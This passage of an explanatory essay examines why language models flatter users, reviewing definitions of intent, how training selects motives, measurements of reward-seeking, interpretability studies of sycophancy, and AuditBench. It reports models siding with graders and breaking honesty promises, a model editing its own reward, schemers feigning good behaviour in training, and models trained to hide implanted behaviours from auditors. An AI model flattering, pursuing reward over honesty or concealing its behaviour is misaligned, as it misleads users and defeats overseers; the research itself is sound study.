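The same reasoning can show whether a flatterer intends to mislead. If users approve only because they believe the praise, their false belief is a means to approval, and Ward and colleagues count necessary means as intended. If users enjoy compliments whether or not they believe them, the false belief is a side effect, like Alice's car. An assistant that hasn't recognized that the argument is weak can't intend to hide its weakness. In an example the paper takes from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian.

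#### Reading intentions from behaviour

Nobody can simply look up what a language model values. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that uses only behaviour. Let M be a situation and Γ(M) what the system does in it. The system behaviourally intends Y if:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed in W as it would be under π)

In words, the system changes what it does once the outcome is guaranteed. Y and W must still be as small as possible. The researchers prove that the two definitions agree for a system that responds optimally to every such change and departs from its default behaviour only when it gains from it.

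For the weak argument, the test would predict different things for the three assistants that earlier sections have compared:

| What is guaranteed | Assistant that seeks approval | Assistant that thinks the user wants encouragement | Assistant that praises out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will approve of any reply | Has no further reason to flatter | Still encourages | Still praises |
| The user already has all the encouragement they want | Still flatters if praise wins approval | Has no further reason to flatter | Still praises |

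Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to agents in CoinRun, a video game where the goal is to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When experimenters put the coin in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so it had not been running there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, and the researchers conclude that it intended to get coins.

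They also tried the definition on GPT-4. When someone who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the person medical help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said "banana", but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

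In a third case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition awkwardly implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the message named the substance. Or the added words may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness.

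Testing for flattery would present the same difficulty. "I'll give you top marks whatever you say" guarantees approval, but it also changes the wording of the prompt, and a verbal habit responds to wording. If the praise stops, the assistant may have lost its reason for giving it, or the new sentence may merely have disturbed the habit. Several differently worded guarantees would give better evidence than one. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), which applies the same approach to language models, found that how consistently models showed such traits depended on their size, their fine-tuning and the prompt.

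#### Motives as useful summaries

Other researchers use a less demanding definition of a motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), an essay on investigating why models misbehave, treats motivations as simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. This definition is meant to avoid assuming a humanlike mind. A model might have one circuit that drives a behaviour and another that simultaneously represents disapproval of it, which would make it hard to say what the model "really" wanted.

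Investigators can measure which factors affect a model's behavior. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) randomly varied 12 features of test environments, such as whether humans were overseeing the model, in more than 600,000 runs of 23 models. If removing oversight doesn't change how often a model misbehaves, oversight probably plays little part in its decisions.

On this view, a habit can be a motive if a short description of it predicts enough of an assistant's behavior. "Praises whatever the user is fond of" might predict its comments on proofs, poems and business plans. "Writes a compliment after the words 'I really like'" predicts much less, so it looks more like a quirk.

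Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) give the most permissive account in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They call a motivation an "X-seeker", a pattern of computation that votes for actions it believes will lead to X. X can be long-term power or a closing bracket after every opening bracket. They concede that this definition can fit any behaviour, because X could be the action the model took. They see this as an advantage, since it lets them describe aims and rote habits in the same terms.

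| Account | Does habitual praise count as a motive? |
|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues, definition based on what the agent values | No, unless the assistant values something the praise brings about |
| Ward and colleagues, behavioural definition | Not if the praise continues whatever outcome is guaranteed |
| Simple factors that explain behaviour | Yes, if a short description predicts replies in many contexts |
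| Mallen and Shlegeris | Yes, because X can be the praise itself |

The permissive accounts are fine for prediction, but they cause trouble in the definition of intent misalignment, because a stock compliment would then show that the assistant had an aim contrary to the user's. Ward and colleagues' stricter idea suits that definition better because it is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "trying", and under it a pure reflex isn't a motive.

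*From personas to intentions*, an essay proposing a science of model motivations, suggests that one model's sycophancy could be a complicated mixture of approval-seeking, instruction-following and uncertainty. If so, habit and a wish for approval may both be partly correct explanations of it.

### Can history cancel a motive?

People who learn that raters rewarded agreement sometimes conclude that the assistant wasn't trying to please anyone, because it was only doing what training taught it. Biologists have a standard warning about this kind of explanation.

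In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler in New Hampshire started flying south on the night of 25 August. Shorter days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold air mass arrived that day. Mayr called these proximate causes. The bird also left because warblers eat insects, would starve in a northern winter and have inherited a tendency to migrate from ancestors that survived by leaving. These are the evolutionary, or ultimate, causes. Both explanations are correct, and both are needed.

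The biologist Niko Tinbergen divided the question further in *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (1963), into four parts: what mechanism produces a behaviour now, how the behaviour developed during the animal's life, how it evolved, and how it helps the animal survive. "Raters preferred agreement" is a historical answer to why the assistant praised the argument. It is compatible with either of two competing answers about the mechanism, "it wanted the user's approval" and "the cue words set off a habit".

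Training resembles an individual's learning at least as much as it resembles evolution, because it repeatedly adjusts one network, while evolution changes populations over generations. Historical and proximate causes also affect each other more than Mayr's example suggests. Kevin Laland and colleagues objected in 2011 that organisms help shape the selection that acts on them. Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, where the assistant writes the replies that training then rewards. If it wrote some early flattering replies to win approval, that aim helped cause its later disposition to flatter. A full account of training origin might then have to include motives, although one could still ask separately what the assistant was aiming at in any particular reply.

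#### What moral philosophers disagree about

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person's history affects their responsibility. Harry Frankfurt argued in the 1970s that responsibility depends on how a person's desires fit together when they act, in particular on whether the person identifies with the desire that moves them, and not on how they came to have it. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that history does matter. They hold that people are responsible when they act from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own, and that a mechanism becomes someone's own only through a certain kind of history, which excludes secret manipulation.

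Suppose someone hypnotizes a colleague into craving the hypnotist's approval, and the colleague then praises the hypnotist's terrible essay. If the colleague fully identified with the craving, they would be responsible for the praise on Frankfurt's view but not on Fischer and Ravizza's. But neither view gives any reason to deny that the colleague praised the essay to win approval. Both sides assume that a manipulated person has motives, and they disagree about whether the person is to blame for acting on them. Intent alignment is about the motive, so even a historical theory of blame does not change how we classify the flattery.

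Fischer and Ravizza also use the idea of tracing. A driver may be too drunk to respond to reasons by the time he hits someone, and never have intended to hit anyone, yet still be responsible because he could respond to reasons when he started drinking. An assistant doesn't choose how it is trained, so tracing the blame for its flattery would usually lead to the developer, who chose the raters, the rewards and the tests for release. The developer could be to blame whether the assistant craved approval or had no aim, so tracing doesn't show whether the assistant had a motive.

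In one philosophical tradition, history helps determine whether something acts for a reason. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguishes a triggering cause, which sets off a behaviour now, from a structuring cause, which explains why the trigger has that effect. Roughly, he thinks an internal state helps give a reason for a behaviour when learning put the state in control of the behaviour because of what the state indicates. For example, training might have caused an internal signal that a user hopes for praise to trigger praise, because the signal was accurate. On Dretske's view, that history would support the claim that the assistant praised the user for a reason, so a behaviour's origin in training can count in favour of a motive.

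### The argument that every disposition is trained

A more direct argument shows why "training made it do that" can't settle the matter:

1. Every disposition of a language model comes from training.
2. If a training origin ruled out intent misalignment, no disposition of a language model could ever be a case of it.
3. Some possible dispositions would clearly be cases of it, such as a steady effort to deceive users and developers in order to gain power.
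4. Therefore, a training origin doesn't by itself rule out intent misalignment.

An assistant that sincerely tries to help also learned to do so in training. If learning a behavior in training ruled out having a motive for it, developers could never make an assistant that was aligned in intent, because any training that made it try to help would show that it wasn't really trying.

The opening premise is a little too strong. A model's architecture affects what it can do, and GPT-4 got the aim of making someone say "banana" from its instructions. But its readiness to take on aims from instructions came from training, and the argument only requires that the disputed dispositions came from training too. Someone could also reject the third premise by saying that language models have no motives. That position is coherent, but it would apply equally to a model with no training history, so it doesn't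 depend on where the behaviour came from.

The best reply accepts the conclusion but stresses the words "by itself". Even if a training origin can't rule out a motive, it can make one less likely. If training repeatedly rewarded praise in almost exactly this situation, habit is enough to explain the praise, without supposing that the assistant wanted anything. Similarly, a shop worker who says "have a nice day" because the manager insists on it may not care how the customer's day goes. By contrast, nobody had rewarded the Anthropic model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* for editing its own reward, so habit explains that behaviour less well.

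Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that an assistant seeks approval and an 80% chance that it flatters from habit. Either kind of assistant would flatter in 75% of replies to prompts like those in training, so seeing it flatter there leaves the chance of approval-seeking at 20%. The developer then penalizes open praise, and the assistant starts leaving the worst flaw out of its comments. If an approval-seeker would do this 60% of the time and a habitual flatterer 5%, the chance that the assistant seeks approval rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.04), or 75%.

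The reply is right about the evidence, but it makes the choice of 20% very important, and knowing that raters rewarded praise isn't enough to set that number. Rewarding praise strengthens a habit of praise, but it would also strengthen a wish for approval that led to the same words. To set the number, we need to know which of the two training tends to produce.

### Which motives does training select?

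Mallen and Shlegeris approach this by asking what each possible motive would cause during training. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. A motive gains influence if it leads to actions that are rewarded. This can be a motive to pursue reward itself or anything that reliably goes along with it.

In the behavioral selection model, three groups of motives could earn the maximum reward. Fitness-seekers aim at reward itself, or at something close to it, such as keeping their influence over the model. Schemers want something further off, such as long-term power, and behave well in training so that they reach deployment. Kludges are collections of narrower motives and habits that happen to fit the training tasks. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), gives "saying sycophantic things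 to the user" as an example of what a kludge might contain. In the simplest case, all three groups behave identically in training but may behave very differently afterwards.

Reward can't choose among motives that earn the same reward, so other influences must. Mallen and Shlegeris list several:

- Current models still behave much as their pretraining inclined them to, partly because training can't reward what they never try.
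- A single general motive may take less of the network to represent than a long list of special ones, and it can guide the model in unfamiliar tasks.
- Habits are quicker to compute, which may favour kludges.
- Developers test models before release and may reject those with obvious bad motives, though this could also favour motives that hide well.

If developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motive for each might be enough. For a reward model trained on human ratings, that motive could be as simple as "write what people like".

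A footnote in their essay raises the possibility that training might change what a model believes its developers want while leaving intact its wish to do what they want. A coding agent that loses reward because it won't hard-code the answer to a faulty test could come to want hard-coded answers, or it could conclude that its developers want them. These would generalize differently, because convincing evidence that the developers don't want hard-coding would stop the agent only in the second case. Similar evidence should also stop a model that flatters because it learned a false belief about what users want.

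#### Measuring selection

Biologists use the Price equation to describe how selection changes a trait. If traits pass on unchanged, it reduces to:

change in average trait = covariance of trait and fitness / average fitness

Suppose 20% of an assistant's replies follow some reasoning about what the user hopes to hear. These replies receive an average reward of 0.7, and the rest average 0.5. The covariance between such reasoning and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.032, and the overall average reward is 0.54. If each reply became more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share with such reasoning would rise by 0.032/0.54, or about six percentage points, to 26%, even if no one rewarded the reasoning itself.

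*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this idea on a small simulated policy and then on small language models. In the simulation, reward depended on an action's quality, and the correlation between that quality and an extra trait was varied. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the change closely matched the equation.

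The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a related equation to forecast a full training process from how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much advantage the reward gave it. After fitting one constant to a single run, the researchers predicted how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs, and the predictions correlated with the results at 0.79. They also used the method to forecast whether different rewards would amplify or suppress a given misbehaviour.

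In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. This framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several models and reinforcement learning setups. Arguments about why traits spread have mostly been qualitative, and the team wants such measurements to provide a way to test them.

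These methods work on traits that someone can score, so they are more useful for studying flattery than for studying the motive behind it. The Price equation predicts no selection between motives that always lead to the same replies.

#### Reward-seeking across one training run

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate motives that look alike in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

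The researchers trained models on invented articles, memos and other documents, about 4,600 for each party's preference. They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader favoured a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred explicit loops. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences reversed.

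The reversal deals with an ambiguity. A model that learned only that graders like compact lists might infer that users like them too, and write them to be helpful. In early experiments, models did make inferences of this kind. With the two parties in conflict, the researchers could compare the copies:

gap = rate of the feature when the grader wants it and users don't − rate when users want it and the grader doesn't

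A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, a negative gap means it sides with users, and a fixed habit would give a gap near zero. To check the method, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

The researchers then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during the run. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

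In one task, the model had to break an explicit promise to be honest in order to complete its work. One copy was given documents saying that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other was given documents saying the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Ratio of the odds |
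|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

In a separate experiment, the team studied versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

A fixed habit of breaking promises can't explain the behaviour of the late version of o3, which depended heavily on what the model believed the grader wanted. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something closer to pursuing a goal than to a reflex. It is less clearly a counterexample to Turner, whose test is whether an agent would take reward over completing its task, because the grader rewarded completing the task in the condition with the most broken promises. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's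 approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose.

There are other reasons for caution. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking on the earlier version to well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general. The trend also varied between evaluations, and the o3 data came from only one training run.

#### Why varied training may favour general motives

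*Physics of RL* (2026) suggests that more diverse reinforcement learning might increase reward-seeking. In its toy model, more diversity makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely to emerge, and enough diversity lets it dominate even if it is very rare at first.

If 1,000 rounds of training all use one kind of task, a habit suited to that task can be reinforced 1,000 times, as often as a general strategy can. If the rounds are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, each specialized habit can be reinforced only ten times, while the general strategy can still be reinforced 1,000 times.

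It's hard to say how far this applies to flattery. Preference training covers many topics, but "be agreeable" may work on most of them, so it could be a general strategy that involves no thought of a grader. Højmark and colleagues tested coding tasks and limit their claims to those. They suggest that the same model might use rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat and reason explicitly about graders when it works as an agent.

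Their method could be adapted to comments on weak arguments. One copy of an assistant would learn that graders reward praise while users want criticism, and another would learn the reverse. If only the first copy gave praise, that would suggest reward-seeking, and if both did, that would suggest habit. If only the second did, the assistant might be trying to help users or to win their approval. Telling those two motives apart would require a case where users approve of a reply that doesn't give them what they want, such as praise they enjoy for a weak argument they are about to submit to a journal.

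## What happens inside a model when it flatters?

An assistant that praises a weak argument might be aiming to please, responding to a perceived request for support, or running a reflex with no aim behind it. A fourth possibility is that its assessment shifts: the user's enthusiasm raises the model's own estimate of the argument, and the praise reflects that estimate. These hypotheses predict different things about a weak argument that its author likes:

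| Hypothesis | Does the model register the flaw? | Only a private grader will see the reply | A stranger likes the argument, not the user | The user asks for criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims to please | Probably | Less praise | Less praise | Criticizes if that seems likely to please |
| Assessment shifts | Less than before | Same praise | Praise, especially if the stranger is an expert | Finds little to criticize |
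| Perceives a request for support | Yes | Less praise | Less praise | Criticizes |
| Runs a reflex | Either | Same praise | Depends on the wording | Still praises if the cue words remain |

More than one hypothesis could be true of the same reply. Most of the relevant experiments test whether a model agrees with wrong answers to factual questions. Researchers can check those answers easily, but the results are less informative about praise.

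### Does the model still register the right answer?

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers called activations. The model then uses the last layer's activations to produce the next word. Researchers can apply that final step to an earlier layer's activations, a technique called the logit lens, to estimate roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there.

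Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, used the logit lens on multiple-choice exam questions that came with a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". Seven small models from different families agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. In the first ten of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's had much of a lead. The model then came to prefer the correct answer if the question included no opinion, but with a wrong opinion it had shifted towards the user's answer by about layer 19 and never developed a strong preference for the correct one.

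This doesn't fit the paper's title very well, because an opinion can't override a preference that never forms. The team also swapped activations between runs with and without the opinion, which raised or lowered Llama's sycophancy as expected. But they did this at the last layer, where swapping activations is close to swapping the answers.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) made similar swaps layer by layer in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. From around layer 12, the user's opinion influenced the place where Llama forms its answer, but Llama retrieved an answer only from layer 17 onwards. A small set of attention heads, which move information from one part of the text to another, carried the opinion. When the team switched these heads off, Llama gave in much less often and still answered ordinary questions almost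 as well.

Most of the same heads also mattered when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". The heads therefore do more than copy a word from the prompt, which is evidence against the simplest kind of reflex.

When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a substantially different set of heads mattered. Several of them strongly represented the model's original, correct answer and seemed to suppress it. A model may therefore still represent the right answer when it abandons that answer under challenge, but fail to retrieve it when the user has already proposed a different one.

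Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models register an error even when a user states it as an opinion. In each of 12 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey identified the attention heads that responded most differently to true and false statements, and those that responded most differently to users' right and wrong opinions. In the median model, 67% of the top heads were the same. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy in judging statements (69% to 70%).

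This is good evidence that the shared heads help a model resist false opinions. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a model gives in, because Pandey chose the heads by comparing prompts with right and wrong opinions, not by comparing replies in which the model gave in with replies in which it held firm. Pandey's results are also compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, since a model could register that a statement is false without developing a preference for the right answer.

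*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports a possible sign of internal conflict in four models that reason step by step. The steps that tied a model to a sycophantic answer were easier to detect from its activations than the steps that tied it to a correct one. The difference was 3.1 to 6.3 percentage points in three models and 13.5 in the fourth. The paper attributes this to models having to suppress correct information in order to agree. Researchers could test that explanation by checking whether the difference is larger when the model is more confident of the right answer.

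If a model registers the user's error, its assessment hasn't simply shifted to match the user's, but the other three hypotheses remain possible. Similarly, when a writer leaves a word that a spellchecker has underlined, the underline doesn't show whether the writer was being polite to a co-author, following instructions or not looking.

### Does it matter whose opinion it is?

If a model flatters to please its user, it should agree less readily with opinions attributed to other people. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing "I believe" to "they believe". First-person opinions produced 13.6% more sycophancy on average than third-person ones. Users' claims to be beginners or experts made little difference, which would be surprising if the models were treating opinions as evidence.

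Newer models are more discerning. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) studied GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took exam questions that each model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer. They attributed the sentence to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or some other source.

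Users had somewhat more influence on the models' answers than their friends did, but experts and reference works had far more than users. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. The researchers conclude that models overuse the generally valuable ability to revise an answer in light of new information.

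In probability theory, how much a model should revise its answer depends on how reliable the person correcting it is. Suppose a model gives answer A a 90% chance of being right, B 4%, and C and D 3% each, and someone says the answer is B. If this person is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, the chance of B rises to only 16%, and the model should stay with A. If they are right 90% of the time, it rises to 53%, and the model should switch. Shapira and colleagues use this kind of calculation only as an ideal, since language models often depart from it.

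#### Changing the audience

The team also tested approval-seeking more directly by telling the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. Both prompts said that only factual correctness would count. The user's wrong belief had about the same effect with both.

To check whether the models had ignored what they were told about the audience, the researchers quizzed them on it and added a side task in which choosing "RELAY" earned points only if the user received the reply. The models passed both checks, so inattention is an unlikely explanation.

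This result counts against the idea that models change factual answers to please a user who is watching. It doesn't rule out a more ingrained aim to please, just as an employee who has learned to agree with the boss may do so even in private notes. The models answered the factual question with a single letter, which left no room for compliments.

#### Shared machinery

To look for a common mechanism, Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 of the billions of weights, or adjustable numbers, in each of two small open models. They estimated the effect of removing a weight w with this formula:

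predicted increase in loss = −w × (rate at which the loss changes with w)

The loss here measures how unlikely the model is to give a sycophantic answer, so removing a high-scoring weight should make such answers rarer. The team did not remove weights that were very important for answering ordinary questions and following instructions.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the chosen weights cut the model's rate of giving in from 57.4% to 37.5% on the kinds of prompt used to choose them. Removing 1,000 similar weights chosen at random had no effect. The targeted removal left the model's general abilities largely intact but made it less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the team chose weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same as before.

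These results support a link between sycophancy and ordinary updating. Both could still come from a simple rule, such as "prefer an answer that someone has endorsed", which would change a model's answers without the model reassessing the question. Such a rule is unlikely in the four commercial models because a source's track record influences their answers. For factual answers in those models, a shifted assessment is therefore the best supported of the four hypotheses. However, users sway the models slightly more than their friends do, so there could also be another influence.

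The link also makes sycophancy harder to measure, because a model can get a low sycophancy score partly by resisting suggestions in general. In a test where half of the suggested answers were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from reliable sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

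### What does the user seem to be asking for?

Shapira and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B gave in 73.6% of the time when users said they wanted a particular wrong answer, compared with 51.3% when users stated a belief or expressed doubt. Llama gave in about equally often in the two cases. The behaviour of these small models is hard to explain as a response to evidence, because a user's wish that an answer were correct is no evidence that it is. The models may have been trying to please the user or taken the wish as an instruction.

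Adding an instruction against sycophancy cut the rate for wishes to 41.8% in Qwen and 4.3% in Llama, so Llama at least could easily avoid sycophancy. But the instruction also lowered Llama's score on a general-knowledge exam from 57.0% to 35.9%, so it did more than correct a misunderstanding about what users wanted.

The best evidence for the hypothesis that models perceive a request for support is the work by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, which found that models often assume advice seekers want validation and that changing this assumption changes their sycophancy. Exam questions hardly test the hypothesis, because someone who proposes answer B in a chemistry quiz has no obvious need for comfort. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes "explicit answer alignment", which is direct agreement with a user's claim at the expense of accuracy, from "affective over-alignment",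 which is praise, encouragement or validation that could mislead the user. A model could be responding to evidence when it agrees and to a perceived emotional need when it praises.

### Are praise and agreement separate?

The strongest evidence that praise and agreement differ inside a model comes from Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They used sums and simple facts that the models knew, with users who made right or wrong claims, and added compliments such as "You are fantastic" to some of the replies. For each behaviour, they calculated a direction in the model's activations:

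direction = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it

They could then steer the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations as it wrote. In Qwen3 30B, steering towards agreement with false claims changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the layers they steered. The largest effect on either of the other behaviours, praise and agreement with true claims, averaged 1.0 point. Steering for praise was similarly selective in Qwen3 30B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points, and the largest effect on either of the other behaviours averaged 7.9 points.

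Qwen3 30B's early layers represented agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones along almost the same direction, but by layer 25 the two directions were nearly unrelated. The model may distinguish the two kinds of agreement internally even when its wording is equally agreeable, though the difference could simply reflect that one reply is true and the other false. The unsteered model almost never accepted a false sum, so the experiment is better evidence of how the model represents sycophantic replies than of why it would choose one.

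The compliments also differ from the praise in the running example. A model can say "You are fantastic" and still give an accurate answer, but calling a weak argument compelling is itself inaccurate. Flattery about someone's work might therefore involve the mechanisms behind both praise and agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no naturalistic test of praise.

The results for factual answers may not extend to this kind of flattery. Shapira and colleagues checked whether removing their 1,000 weights also reduced overly positive feedback and excessive validation, and found no consistent evidence of a shared mechanism.

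Even agreement can work differently in different models. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared two kinds of sycophancy, giving in to the user on a fact and adopting the user's opinion after first taking a neutral position. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognize one kind and tested them on the other. The score below is the chance that a probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

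| Training → test | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts → facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts → opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions → opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions → facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma seems to represent the two kinds similarly and Llama quite differently. Steering showed the same pattern. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) concludes from such differences that a single sycophancy score measures how much a model agrees but not why, and that two models with the same score may need different remedies.

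All four hypotheses remain open for praise of a weak argument. Researchers could adapt the audience test by asking an assistant for comments that the author will read and a score that only a journal editor will see. Warm comments with a low score would suggest that the assistant's assessment had not shifted. If the comments stayed warm when only the editor would read them, a reflex would be a more likely explanation. To test whether the assistant aims to please or thinks the author is asking for support, researchers could also include authors who enjoy compliments but have said they need criticism.

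### What can steering and probes show about motive?

If a model stops flattering when researchers make it behave like a sceptic, that doesn't necessarily mean it flattered because it had been playing an agreeable character. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, ran such an experiment on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They used persona directions that other researchers had calculated from a model's activations as it played various roles. The test questions gave the user's view on a philosophical issue and then asked for the model's.

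Steering towards Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate reduced the models' preference for the user's view. The average reduction was 68% in Gemma, and 98% in Qwen, of that produced by a direction built specifically from examples of sycophancy. In a small check, Qwen steered towards Skeptic or Judge still gave the correct answer on all 16 factual claims, so the steering had not made it disagree with everything.

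Steering towards the agreeable roles Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator had weak and inconsistent effects on sycophancy, though it should have increased it if flattery came from an agreeable persona. Qwen was already so sycophantic that it had little room to increase, but that doesn't explain the result in Gemma, which had plenty. Steering Qwen in random directions also reduced its sycophancy somewhat, so part of the effect of steering it may have come from disturbing the model at all.

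One example shows that a model's compliments and its opinion can vary separately. A user writing as John Locke asked Gemma to evaluate his view of knowledge. Without steering, Gemma called the conversation an honour and sided with him. When the researchers steered it towards Skeptic, it wrote "I must respectfully disagree". But when they made it choose between two fixed answers, it chose the same one with and without steering.

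Steering shows that a change inside the model can alter its behaviour, but not that the model originally behaved as it did because it lacked what was added. Coffee can keep a student awake in a lecture even if boredom, rather than a lack of caffeine, was making the student sleepy. Similarly, steering a model towards Skeptic might weaken a wish for approval, change what the model takes the user to want, or interrupt a reflex. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) reports a preliminary finding that, in small models, the direction for sycophancy most resembles the one for extraversion. This is even weaker evidence of motive, because it rests only on how similar the directions are.

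A probe that detects one form of sycophancy may not detect another. Shapira and colleagues trained one that recognized agreement with a user's suggestion with 99.4% accuracy. When the user challenged an answer the model had given, the probe's accuracy fell to 50.8%, about the same as guessing. The probe still tended to give sycophantic replies higher scores, but its cutoff no longer separated them from other replies. Even a probe that worked for every form of sycophancy would only show that the activations contain information about sycophancy, not that the model uses this information to pursue an aim.

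### Models trained to hide a behaviour

Researchers studying why a model flatters rarely know the right answer in advance. They can get around this by implanting a behaviour themselves and checking whether an investigator discovers it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, March 2026) provides 56 models for this purpose, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 implanted behaviours. "Defer-To-Users" models agree with users who are wrong, while "Flattery" models always flatter the user in a way that seems appropriate. "Contextual Optimism" models give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behave normally with everyone else.

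The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on data that included 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary chats. They trained others on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. When told they were PRISM-4, these models behaved as the documents described.

Many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess. One method trained models to imitate replies that didn't reveal the behaviour. The other, called KTO, also penalized confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

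| Implanted through | Confession rate before secrecy training | After KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | about 51% | about 2% |
| Demonstrations | about 9% | about 1% |

Sheshadri and colleagues find it surprising that models trained only on demonstrations confessed at all, since the demonstrations never described the behaviour.

An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It reliably identified flattery through ordinary conversation, because the models flattered users in so many replies. Deference to users who are wrong was harder to find. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 investigations when it could only chat with the model, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing tool.

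#### Why were document-trained models easier to audit?

When the models had the same imitation-based secrecy training and the agent could only chat with them, it succeeded in 40% of investigations of document-trained models and about 34% of investigations of demonstration-trained models. The gap became much wider when the agent had a tool that removed the chat format and made the model continue many pieces of raw text. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 87% of investigations of document-trained models, but its success rate on demonstration-trained models rose comparatively little.

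The obvious explanation is that document-trained models had learned descriptions of their behaviour, and continuing raw text is a good way to bring those descriptions out. Demonstration-trained models had mostly learned the behaviour itself. Similarly, someone who has read a report on their habit of interrupting people can describe it better than someone who just picked up the habit from others.

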